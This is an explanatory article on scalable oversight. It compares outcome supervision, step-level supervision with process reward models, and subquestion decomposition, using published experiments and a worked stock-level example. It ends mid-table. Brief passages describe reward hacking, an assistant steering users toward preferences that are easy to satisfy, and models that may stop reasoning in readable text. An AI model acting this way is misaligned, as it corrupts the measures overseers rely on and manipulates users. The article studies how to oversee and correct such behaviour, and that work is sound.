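# Overseeing AI reasoning by subquestions or by steps: how the two methods work, scale and compare

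## What the overseer checks: answers, steps or subquestions

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks whose results the overseer, a person or trusted model, cannot reliably judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) count labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision, and they require supervision to stay effective after models have reached broadly human-level performance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of evaluating and steering a system that has far more resources than the overseer and whose reasoning the overseer cannot reproduce.

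Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They may not consult clinicians or textbooks. The model has probably absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much that is outdated or debunked, and the group can't easily tell which of the two a given answer relies on. In experiments of this kind, experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result. Researchers can then find out whether the oversight worked, which nobody could do if the model had already surpassed the experts.

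When the overseer cannot judge an answer, they can look at how the model reached it. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called chain of thought. The model writes it in one continuous context, which is the text available to the model as it writes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) lists chain of thought as one of four things that overseers can examine today, along with a model's internal activations, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. The institute also warns that models may not keep reasoning in readable text. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text.

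Even with the model's reasoning in writing, an overseer has to choose what to give feedback on. Outcome supervision is feedback on the final answer only, while step-level supervision is feedback on each intermediate step of the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), like many papers, calls step-level supervision "process supervision".

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer through a wrong step. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12, which is right. Outcome supervision marks this solution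 as correct, while a person who reads the steps would reject the second line. The researchers chose the example because it was so bad, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

All the models in that comparison wrote out their steps, which makes step-level supervision possible, but some received feedback only on the final number. Uesato and colleagues point out that even ratings of steps can be outcome feedback, if the rater simply defers to how things turned out. Their general rule is that outcome supervision suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. For example, an engineer can optimise a computer chip's layout for power consumption and area without being able to say what makes a layout good, whereas supervising the design process would take detailed expert knowledge.

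### Ought's case for supervising process

In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit, made a general case against relying on outcomes. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems that developers optimise as a whole for their final results, such as MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero has a component that looks like a model of the world, but because training tunes all the components together for reward, that component need not represent anything a person could interpret. At the other end are systems that rely on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps".

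People already trust some work because of its structure. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules, although they had no earlier telescopes of its kind to learn from. Ought gives the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. A careful reader first makes the question precise and searches for papers, then checks whether each one addresses the question, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reader summarises only the studies that pass. If none do, the reader relaxes the question and searches again. Someone else can check each of these parts without ever learning what the supplements did.

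Ought's argument has a short-term and a long-term part. The short-term part is about which tasks AI will become good at. Data on outcomes are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, but hard or impossible to get for forecasts over decades, policy decisions and much theoretical research. If developers can break these long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, people can demonstrate and judge the short ones, and AI can help with work that can't be supervised by its outcomes.

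The long-term part concerns reward hacking, or scoring well on a reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward proxies, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Uesato and colleagues explain how supervising the process changes the incentive. An assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction is rewarded for nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later shift in their preferences adds nothing to the rating of the action that caused it, so training does not push the assistant to shift preferences, though it may still do so.

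Ought also argues that process-based and outcome-based systems both tend to become entrenched, but outcome-based ones more strongly, partly because components lose their separate meanings when a system is trained end to end. In 2022 Ought thought it was not yet settled which kind the most powerful systems would be, and concluded that process-based methods should be developed before anyone urgently needed them.

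Much of this depends on whether long tasks can be reduced to short ones that are meaningful on their own, as the short-term argument assumes. Ought describes this reduction as the fundamental problem to solve, and the 2022 post does not solve it. Another objection is that a system with thousands of individually sensible parts may be harder to predict than one optimised for a known goal in a known environment. If so, limited human attention would be more useful for specifying the goal. This objection is strongest for tasks where someone can measure the goal, which is not the case in Ought's leading examples.

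The definition makes comparison difficult because it joins decomposition and supervision, which can occur separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a short guide to breaking reasoning tasks into small and mostly independent ones, presents decomposition as a prerequisite for supervising a model's reasoning more easily. But a person can grade the lines of a chain of thought that nobody decomposed, and a model can work through a list of subquestions that nobody checks. A later forum post, *Thoughts on process based supervision*, describes a hypothetical AI that prints step 1, then step 1.1, then step 1.1.1, with some thinking between lines. People audit a random selection of the printouts and use their ratings as a training signal. The printout looks like a tree of tasks, but a single system wrote all of it in one run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), by contrast, lists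 supervising intermediate reasoning steps separately from proposals to split a hard evaluation into subproblems that people can supervise and recombine.

### Four differences between the methods

Subquestion decomposition means splitting a question into simpler questions whose answers combine into an answer to the original. Splitting some of those questions again produces a subquestion tree, whose leaves are the questions left unsplit. Recomposition means combining the subanswers into an answer to the parent question. The method can differ from step-level supervision in who sets the structure, what context each piece is produced from, what the overseer judges, and whether the judgement is used for training or for the current answer.

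In a chain of thought, the model divides its reasoning into steps as it writes. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line so that the steps would be easy to separate, and a step is therefore whatever falls between two line breaks. In decomposition, someone has to pose each subquestion before it can be answered. The system's designer may do this, as with the iron supplements, or the system may do it itself. Ought treats decomposing a task as one more subtask, and expects this to scale better. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote a list of subquestions after being shown worked examples based on 14 questions. It revised the list after each round of answers until it signalled that it had enough information.

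A model writing a chain of thought can see the original question and all its earlier steps. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context that does not contain the original question. If a subquestion depends on the answer to another, the model includes that answer in the new subquestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted this isolation so that a hint in the original question, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, could not affect a subanswer unless the subquestion repeated it. But each subquestion then has to make sense by itself. Their model sometimes failed to write such subquestions, so the researchers extended the worked examples to correct this. They also tested an intermediate form, chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes subquestions and subanswers one after another in a single context, so the subanswers are not isolated.

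A step checker judges each step given the question and all the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered cases such as steps that were technically valid but subtly misleading. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that contains incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Step labels can also train a process reward model, which then scores steps in place of people. Steps are easiest to judge when someone can verify their answers immediately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks step labels.

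In decomposition, the overseer can judge whether a subanswer is right for its subquestion without judging the rest of the problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a general scheme in which people check the easier subtasks, and their judgements are then used to assess the main task. They doubt that every subtask will be easy, since experts will still disagree about some, but decomposition is still useful if people can judge each subtask correctly more readily than the whole. Checking only the subanswers doesn't establish whether the subquestions were the right ones to ask or whether the parent answer follows from the subanswers. Bowkis and colleagues say that recombining subanswers can introduce errors even when each one is sound.

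**Training or answering.** Either method can be used to train a model or to check its answers, so this difference is independent of the other three. Lightman and colleagues used their step labels to train a reward model, which picked the best of many sampled solutions. They did not use the labels to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues also selected among solutions this way, but they trained the model that wrote them as well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had their model split questions at the time of answering, whereas iterated amplification repeatedly trains a model to give directly the answers it reaches through decomposition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much work on scalable oversight is about producing training signals, while the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.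 A wrong judgement at the time of answering lets one bad answer through, while a wrong judgement in training can affect every answer the model gives afterwards.

### A stock question checked both ways

A shop that opens only on weekdays has 840 units of a product in stock. It sells 65 units per trading day and expects a delivery in 14 calendar days. Does it run out before the delivery arrives?

Suppose that a model writes the following chain of thought:

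1. 840 / 65 is about 12.9.
2. 12.9 is less than 14.
3. So yes, the shop runs out first.

The correct answer is no. Any 14 consecutive calendar days contain 10 weekdays, on which the shop sells 10 × 65 = 650 units, leaving 190 when the delivery comes. The model mistakenly compared 12.9 trading days with 14 calendar days.

An overseer with the correct answer could mark this one wrong without looking at the steps, but the mark would not show where the mistake is. Outcome supervision does worse if the delivery is 20 calendar days away. The shop then has at least 14 trading days before the delivery and needs 910 units to cover them, so it does run out. The same faulty comparison (12.9 is less than 20) now leads to the right answer, and the overseer gives it full marks.

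A step checker who sees the whole question passes the first step, since the division is correct. The second step is a true statement about two numbers, and a checker who saw only that line would have no reason to object. The checker who sees the whole question knows that the shop closes at weekends, and can therefore see that the numbers count different things and reject the comparison, but could also miss this. A labeller using Lightman and colleagues' three labels might call the second step neutral, because it is valid but misleading, and mark only the conclusion as negative.

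For decomposition the outcome depends on the questions. Here are two ways to split the problem, each with correct subanswers:

| Split | Subquestion | Subanswer |
|---|---|---|
| With trading days | A shop opens only on weekdays. On how many of the next 14 calendar days is it open? | 10 |
| | At 65 units per day, how many units does a shop sell in 10 days? | 650 |
| | Is 650 more than 840? | No |
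| Without trading days | At 65 units per day, how many days do 840 units last? | About 12.9 |
| | A delivery arrives in 14 calendar days. How many days until delivery? | 14 |

The split with trading days prevents the error because its first subquestion requires converting calendar days to trading days. The model can answer that subquestion without knowing anything about stock or deliveries. Recomposition then requires little more than comparing sales before the delivery with the stock. Sales do not exceed the stock, so the shop does not run out.

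In the split without trading days, both subanswers are true, so an overseer who checks only the leaves will approve them. The error now occurs in recomposition, where the model has to combine 12.9 days and 14 days. If it compares them directly, it answers yes. An overseer who checks that stage against the original question can still catch the mistake, but only by noticing what the step checker had to notice in the second line of the chain of thought. Whoever wrote the split with trading days noticed it before there were any answers to check.

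## How step-level supervision works

In the stock question, one person judged the three steps of one solution. Nobody can do that for everything a model writes, so researchers collect a limited number of such judgements and train a process reward model (PRM) to make the rest. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a loop in which researchers generate step-labelled data, train a PRM on it and use the PRM to get better solutions, which become new data.

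### From sampled solutions to a trained scorer

To collect data, researchers sample several solutions to each problem from a model called the generator and split them into steps, often at line breaks. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) splits them at blank lines instead. A step may therefore be a single equation or a whole paragraph of argument.

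People then label the steps as positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues defined these labels more strictly than their names suggest. A neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contain only computations that a labeller could easily verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. In the first phase, labellers compared alternative next steps and could write their own, but many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. This phase supplied only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

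Stopping at the first mistake keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of feedback then give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists people and the outcomes of sampled continuations as the two main sources of step labels.

A PRM takes the question and the solution so far and returns a score for the newest step. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024):

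pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

Here q is the question, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the earlier steps, xₜ is the step to score, and pₜ is the estimated probability that this step is correct. A solution with ten steps gets ten scores. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from final answers. It gives the whole solution x one score, p = ORM(q, x), which estimates the probability that the final answer is correct.

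Training reduces a loss that compares scores with labels. If pₜ is the PRM's score for a step, and yₜ is 1 if the labeller accepted the step and 0 if they rejected it, the usual loss is −yₜ log pₜ − (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ). For an accepted step, the loss is about 0.05 if the PRM's score was 0.95 and 2.3 if it was 0.10, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Lightman and colleagues had a language model predict the label as a single token after each step, so one pass over a solution gives all its scores. Other PRMs, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues call generative, write a critique of the step before scoring it.

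PRMs with the same formula can estimate different things, depending on their labels. Lightman and colleagues' labels stop at the first mistake, so each score estimates whether a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. Uesato and colleagues labelled whether all the steps so far were correct, so every step after a major mistake also counts as incorrect. Zhang and colleagues distinguish PRMs from value models, which predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. In the stock question with a 20-day delivery, a value model could reasonably give the faulty comparison a high score because it leads to the right answer.

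### Combining the step scores

Ranking whole solutions requires a rule for combining a solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores and defined the product as the probability that every step is correct. This follows from the chain rule of probability if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. The main alternative is to rate a solution by its lowest step score.

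Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of the wrong stock solution at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, with the last score lower because the conclusion looks a little doubtful. The product is 0.513 and the minimum is 0.60. A correct solution with ten steps at 0.95 each has a product of about 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, so it wins under both rules. If the same argument took 14 steps at 0.95 each, its product would be 0.49 and it would lose under the product rule, but it would still win under the minimum rule.

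| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.513 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fourteen steps at 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Three steps at 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nine steps at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The penalty for length is justified when each extra step adds a real chance of error, since a longer solution is then more likely to contain a mistake. But if the generator merely uses more line breaks and the PRM still scores each fragment at 0.95, the penalty is arbitrary.

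Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that the product is slightly biased against long solutions, but they kept it. It did marginally better than the minimum on their test, with 78.2% of problems solved against 77.6%, a difference of three problems in 500. When they treated neutral steps as negative instead of positive, the minimum did better, with 77.8% against 77.4%.

The geometric mean removes the penalty by taking the k-th root of the product of k scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses it for solutions to problems with images and describes it as sensitive to any low-scoring step. But that sensitivity weakens as solutions get longer. In the last two rows of the table, the geometric mean ranks a ten-step solution with one almost certainly wrong step slightly above a three-step solution with moderate scores throughout, while the product and the minimum both rank the ten-step solution lower.

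Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how much the rule for combining step scores matters when everything else stays fixed. Zheng took pools of 32 solutions, deleted a step from one solution, rescored the edited version, and put it in the pool in place of another candidate. This changed the top-ranked solution more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two datasets, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. With a PRM from the Qwen family of models, the difference was only one or two points and not statistically significant.

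With that PRM, the two rules were also almost equally accurate on the unedited pools. Both gave 447 correct answers on 500 grade-school problems, and they gave 372 and 369 on 500 harder ones. But they picked different solutions for 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the harder ones. Someone who only wants the final answer can therefore mostly ignore the choice of rule, but it will often change which solution an overseer reads. Zheng cautions that a change of solution does not show that the reasoning got worse.

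The right rule also depends on what the scores estimate. If each score covers all the steps so far, as with Uesato and colleagues' labels, the last one covers the whole solution, and multiplying them would count doubt about an early step again at every later step. A similar problem arises with automatic labels based on eventual success. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on such labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements of the steps themselves. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern. But *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only marginal differences between the minimum, average, product and last score.

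*CoLD* (2025) reports that length also biases the step scores themselves, so changing the rule does not remove every effect of length. The paper's correction includes a penalty for length, which suggests that the scores tend to favour longer solutions. If so, multiplying the scores may partly offset this bias, while taking their geometric mean would leave it in place.

### Using the scores

The simplest use, called best-of-N, is to sample N solutions and keep the one with the highest score. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. A weighted vote combines the two by adding up the scores for each final answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. Suppose three solutions to the stock question wrongly answer yes and score 0.3 each, while one correctly answers no and scores 0.8. Best-of-N picks the correct solution, but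 the weighted vote picks yes, by 0.9 to 0.8.

Voting still often helps in practice. Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer error was about one percentage point lower with the weighted vote than with the top-scored solution, and *SCAN* (2025) also reports better results from weighted voting. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain. Voting also requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it suits numbers much better than proofs or policy advice.

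The more solutions best-of-N compares, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong but gets a high score from the PRM. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that, with a conventional PRM used as a baseline, best-of-N accuracy on one set of word problems fell from 43.6% with 8 samples to 29.5% with 128.

A PRM can also guide a search while the generator is still writing. The generator proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from the best. This saves the computation that best-of-N uses to finish solutions that went wrong early, but each choice is based on less information. When Uesato and colleagues selected after every step instead of after the full solution, final-answer error rose by one to two points.

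Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that the best method depended on the difficulty of the problem. By choosing the method based on difficulty, they nearly outperformed best-of-N in some cases with a quarter of the computation. They first tried a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels, but its mistakes were easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They attributed this to GPT-4 having written the labelled solutions, whereas their own came from PaLM 2, a Google model. A PRM may therefore need labels on the kind of solutions it will judge. The third use of a PRM is as a reward for training the generator, which pushes the generator towards whatever the PRM scores highly.

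### The 2022 experiment on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained variants of a 70-billion-parameter model and tested them on 1,319 problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. A program can compute final-answer error, but to measure reasoning error, people checked each model's steps on 200 problems it had answered correctly.

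The researchers compared two ways of training a generator. One generator learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counted as process supervision. The other started from five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the procedure. The researchers also compared an outcome reward model with a process reward model (PRM) by using each to choose among solutions from the same generator. Of these models, only the PRM learned from labels on individual steps.

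| Generator trained on | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two generators gave almost equally many wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers made more reasoning errors (19.8% against 11.4%). An overseer who looked only at the answers would have missed most of the difference. The reasoning error rates are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. The first ranges from 7.9% if both raters had to mark an error to 31.7% if one was enough, and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%, so the ranges overlap.

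In the last two rows, which compare the reward models directly, step labels made little difference. The 0.7-point difference in final-answer error corresponds to about nine test problems. One reason may be that the outcome reward model had also learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

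This would also explain why reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when they trained the five-example generator on the solutions that the outcome reward model rated highest, instead of on all solutions with the right answer. No person had labelled a step. Training with an outcome reward model also gave the lowest final-answer error in the study, 12.7%, with a reasoning error of 3.4%. Training with a PRM gave 12.9% and 3.8%.

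### The 2023 experiment on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They trained their reward models from GPT-4 and used MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Labellers produced almost 1.1 million step labels. The researchers removed quality-control items and labels that the labellers could not complete, then trained on the remaining 800,000 or so, which covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They released the dataset as PRM800K. They also used 4,500 problems from the original MATH test set for training, so they tested on the remaining 500.

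For each test problem, the researchers sampled 1,860 solutions, had each reward model choose one and graded its final answer. The process reward model (PRM) chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. A larger sample can help because it is more likely to include a rare correct solution. On one problem the researchers chose as an example, the generator succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so only about two of the 1,860 samples would be correct. A majority vote would miss these, but the PRM ranked a correct one first.

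In another example, the PRM wrongly accepted a solution that had a sequence repeating every 12 terms instead of every 10. Lightman and colleagues note that it occasionally misses counting mistakes of this kind.

The two reward models in the main comparison learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose solutions were carefully selected. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large PRM labelled the solutions instead of humans. The small reward models trained on the same solutions, and only the type of label varied. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data, up to 200 solutions per problem.

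Outcome labels worked better when the large PRM supplied them than when a program only checked the final answer, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by accident. This second experiment removes the difference in data, but it measures how well small models learn from another model's labels, which contain some mistakes.

**Active learning.** Lightman and colleagues chose which solutions to label by active learning, which means picking the examples from which a model is likely to learn most. They mostly chose convincing wrong solutions, which the current PRM scored highly although the final answer was wrong. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the PRM has missed. In the experiment with small models, 80% of the selected solutions were of this kind, and the researchers estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labels to train an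 equally good PRM. They also tried retraining the selecting model during the process, but this was unstable and brought no gain.

To test the reward models on unfamiliar questions, the researchers used recent Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and the AMC mathematics competitions, all published after the models' training data. There were 234 questions (224 in the paper's text, 234 in its results table), with 100 samples for each. The PRM got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On each of the three Advanced Placement exams, the PRM did better than majority voting and the outcome reward model did worse. In calculus, the PRM scored 86.7%, majority voting 80.0% and the outcome reward model 68.9%. This is evidence that the PRM had learned something beyond one dataset, although the questions were all technical problems that anyone with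 an answer key can grade.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called the result a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for a safer method. Here, the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better. OpenAI limited this claim to mathematics and said that nobody knew how far it would generalise.

### Why the two results differ

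Lightman and colleagues favour the amount of step-level feedback as the explanation. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on 9,856 step labels, about one for every 80 in PRM800K. In the experiment with small models, a little step-level supervision gave similar results to a lot of outcome supervision, and step-level supervision gave better results as the number of step labels grew. Uesato and colleagues also had too few step labels to train their PRM from scratch, so they started it from the parameters of their outcome reward model, which probably kept the two models similar.

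Difficulty probably matters too. Most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks another solution as wrong, and much more from one that marks the failing step. On grade-school problems, the outcome reward model seems to have learned much of what step labels would have taught it. Uesato and colleagues also chose among 96 solutions instead of 1,860, so the advantage that Lightman and colleagues saw increase with the number of solutions had less room to grow.

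The experiments also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded only the final answers of the solutions their PRM chose. They did not measure whether those solutions contained fewer wrong steps, which is where Uesato and colleagues had found the larger difference. Zhang and colleagues later showed that a PRM can be better at picking solutions with correct answers but worse at finding wrong steps. They compared a PRM trained on PRM800K with one trained on a larger set of automatic labels. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM trained on automatic labels averaged 65.9% correct final answers, against 64.9% for the PRM800K one and 66.2% for majority voting. The PRM trained on PRM800K was much better at finding the first wrong step, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

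In several other PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's overall score is the product or minimum of its step scores, such a PRM works much like an outcome reward model. High best-of-N accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a PRM checks the reasoning, which is what an overseer needs it to do.

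Later work has confirmed the advantage of PRMs in mathematics but suggests that it may not hold more broadly. Lee and colleagues trained PRMs and outcome reward models from the same base models. In mathematics, the conventional PRM beat its outcome-trained counterpart, as in 2023. Across 14 subjects including law and health, the two performed about equally, and the best results came from an outcome reward model that writes out a verification before giving its verdict. However, a language model produced the step labels for these subjects, while people produced those for mathematics, so worse labels may partly explain why the PRM lost its advantage.

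Recent PRMs can have only a small advantage over majority voting, even in mathematics. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), a standard PRM choosing among 16 solutions averaged 55.0% on four benchmarks with images, most of them mathematical, while majority voting averaged 54.3%. The best PRM tested reached 56.5%. The generators are also much better than those in the first experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over only eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter model solved 87.1% of MATH problems.

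### Problems that the labellers could judge

Both founding experiments tested step-level supervision only on problems whose steps the labellers could judge. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one route, but supplied the correct final answer because it could help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. They also needed the answer key to select convincing wrong solutions, because without it they could not have identified automatically which highly scored solutions were wrong.

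Both teams also filtered out cases that people found hard to judge. Uesato and colleagues dropped about 20% of their data because an annotator often disagreed with the others or because annotators had flagged the problem as ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers to the main phase only if they agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, and discarded labels where the labeller could not complete the task. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but they remove the cases that scalable oversight is about, in which the overseer may have no answer key, no reference solution and no researcher who knows which step is wrong.

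## Where step labels come from when people cannot supply them

Human step labels are expensive, and on hard enough problems people can no longer tell which step is wrong. Most research on substitutes has aimed to reduce the expense. Researchers have derived step labels from sampled continuations, another model's judgement, formal tools and final answers alone. These substitutes also matter when people can't identify the wrong step, because they change what the overseer has to be able to check.

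### Counting how often a step leads to the right answer

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They took a problem with a known answer, cut a solution off after some step, and had a model they called the completer write several continuations from there. A program then compared the final answers with the known one. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning it estimates a probability by random sampling.

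If 6 of 8 continuations from a step reach the correct answer, the step gets a soft label of 6/8 = 0.75. Its hard label would be 1, because a hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. With eight continuations per step, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems without anyone reading them. The method instead requires computing, with 80 continuations for a ten-step solution.

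*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces this computation with OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first error by binary search, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains. Suppose a 16-step solution ends in a wrong answer. The method samples continuations after step 8. If one of them reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first eight steps as sound and searches the second half for the error. If none does, it searches the first half. Four such tests single out one step, so at eight continuations per test, the method needs 32 continuations instead of the 128 needed to test every step.

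PRMs trained on these labels did better than PRMs trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd's labels. When Google's Gemini Pro generated 64 solutions per problem, weighting the majority vote by the PRM's scores raised accuracy on 500 competition problems from 67.2% to 69.4%.

### Why the count measures recovery

The share of correct endings depends on the completer as well as on the step. In the stock question with a delivery in 14 calendar days, suppose a model begins with the correct division, 840 / 65 ≈ 12.9. Six of eight continuations allow for weekends and correctly answer no, so the step gets 0.75. If the model had miscalculated and written 12.1, the same six continuations would compare 12.1 trading days with the ten before the delivery and still answer no, so the false step would also get 0.75. If the completer never allows for weekends, all continuations from the correct division end in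 the wrong answer, and the correct step gets 0.

More sampling does not remove this problem. If the completer reaches the right answer from a step with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* continuations succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A false step with *p* = 0.1 has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with 4 continuations, 57% with 8 and 97% with 32. But a correct step in a hard problem may also have *p* = 0.1, and with 8 continuations it has a 43% chance of getting a 0. Adding continuations therefore mislabels fewer correct steps but more false ones.

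Wang and colleagues saw part of this when they hand-labelled 160 steps from solutions to grade-school problems. With four continuations, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. Adding continuations made the hard labels less accurate, which the researchers attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as continuations were added, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

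Label quality also depended on how well the completer could solve the problems. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not seen the test questions in training gave clearly worse ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the completer should learn the questions in advance. That is practical for building a dataset, but it means the labels are most reliable on problems the completer can already solve. Wang and colleagues also found that a small reward model did worse than majority voting at choosing among a larger generator's solutions.

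The method works only if someone has already solved the problem or a program can recognise a correct answer, because otherwise it cannot count correct answers.

### Testing whether a checker finds the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems, in which people marked the earliest wrong step or confirmed that there was none. It tests whether a PRM or a prompted language model can do the same. The problems come from four sources, in order of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (high-school competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level).

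The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on flawless solutions. A checker that finds the first error in 22.3% of flawed solutions and accepts 95.4% of flawless ones gets 2 × 22.3 × 95.4 / (22.3 + 95.4) = 36.1, compared with an ordinary average of 58.9. A checker that accepts every solution gets 0 because it finds no errors.

Among the half of the solutions that have the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step is 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Checking the final answer is therefore a less reliable test of the reasoning on harder problems. Monte Carlo labels have the same weakness, because a wrong step that didn't keep the original solution from reaching the right answer often won't keep the continuations from reaching it either.

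### Asking another model to judge the steps

A language model can also label steps directly. The researcher gives it the problem and a solution and asks whether each step is correct. This doesn't require a known answer, but it assumes the model can recognise the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Monte Carlo labels on the same 860,000 solutions. The judge was the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on the human labels of PRM800K, and tested all three on ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions. The first ProcessBench column gives the average over all four groups.

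| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Correct answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
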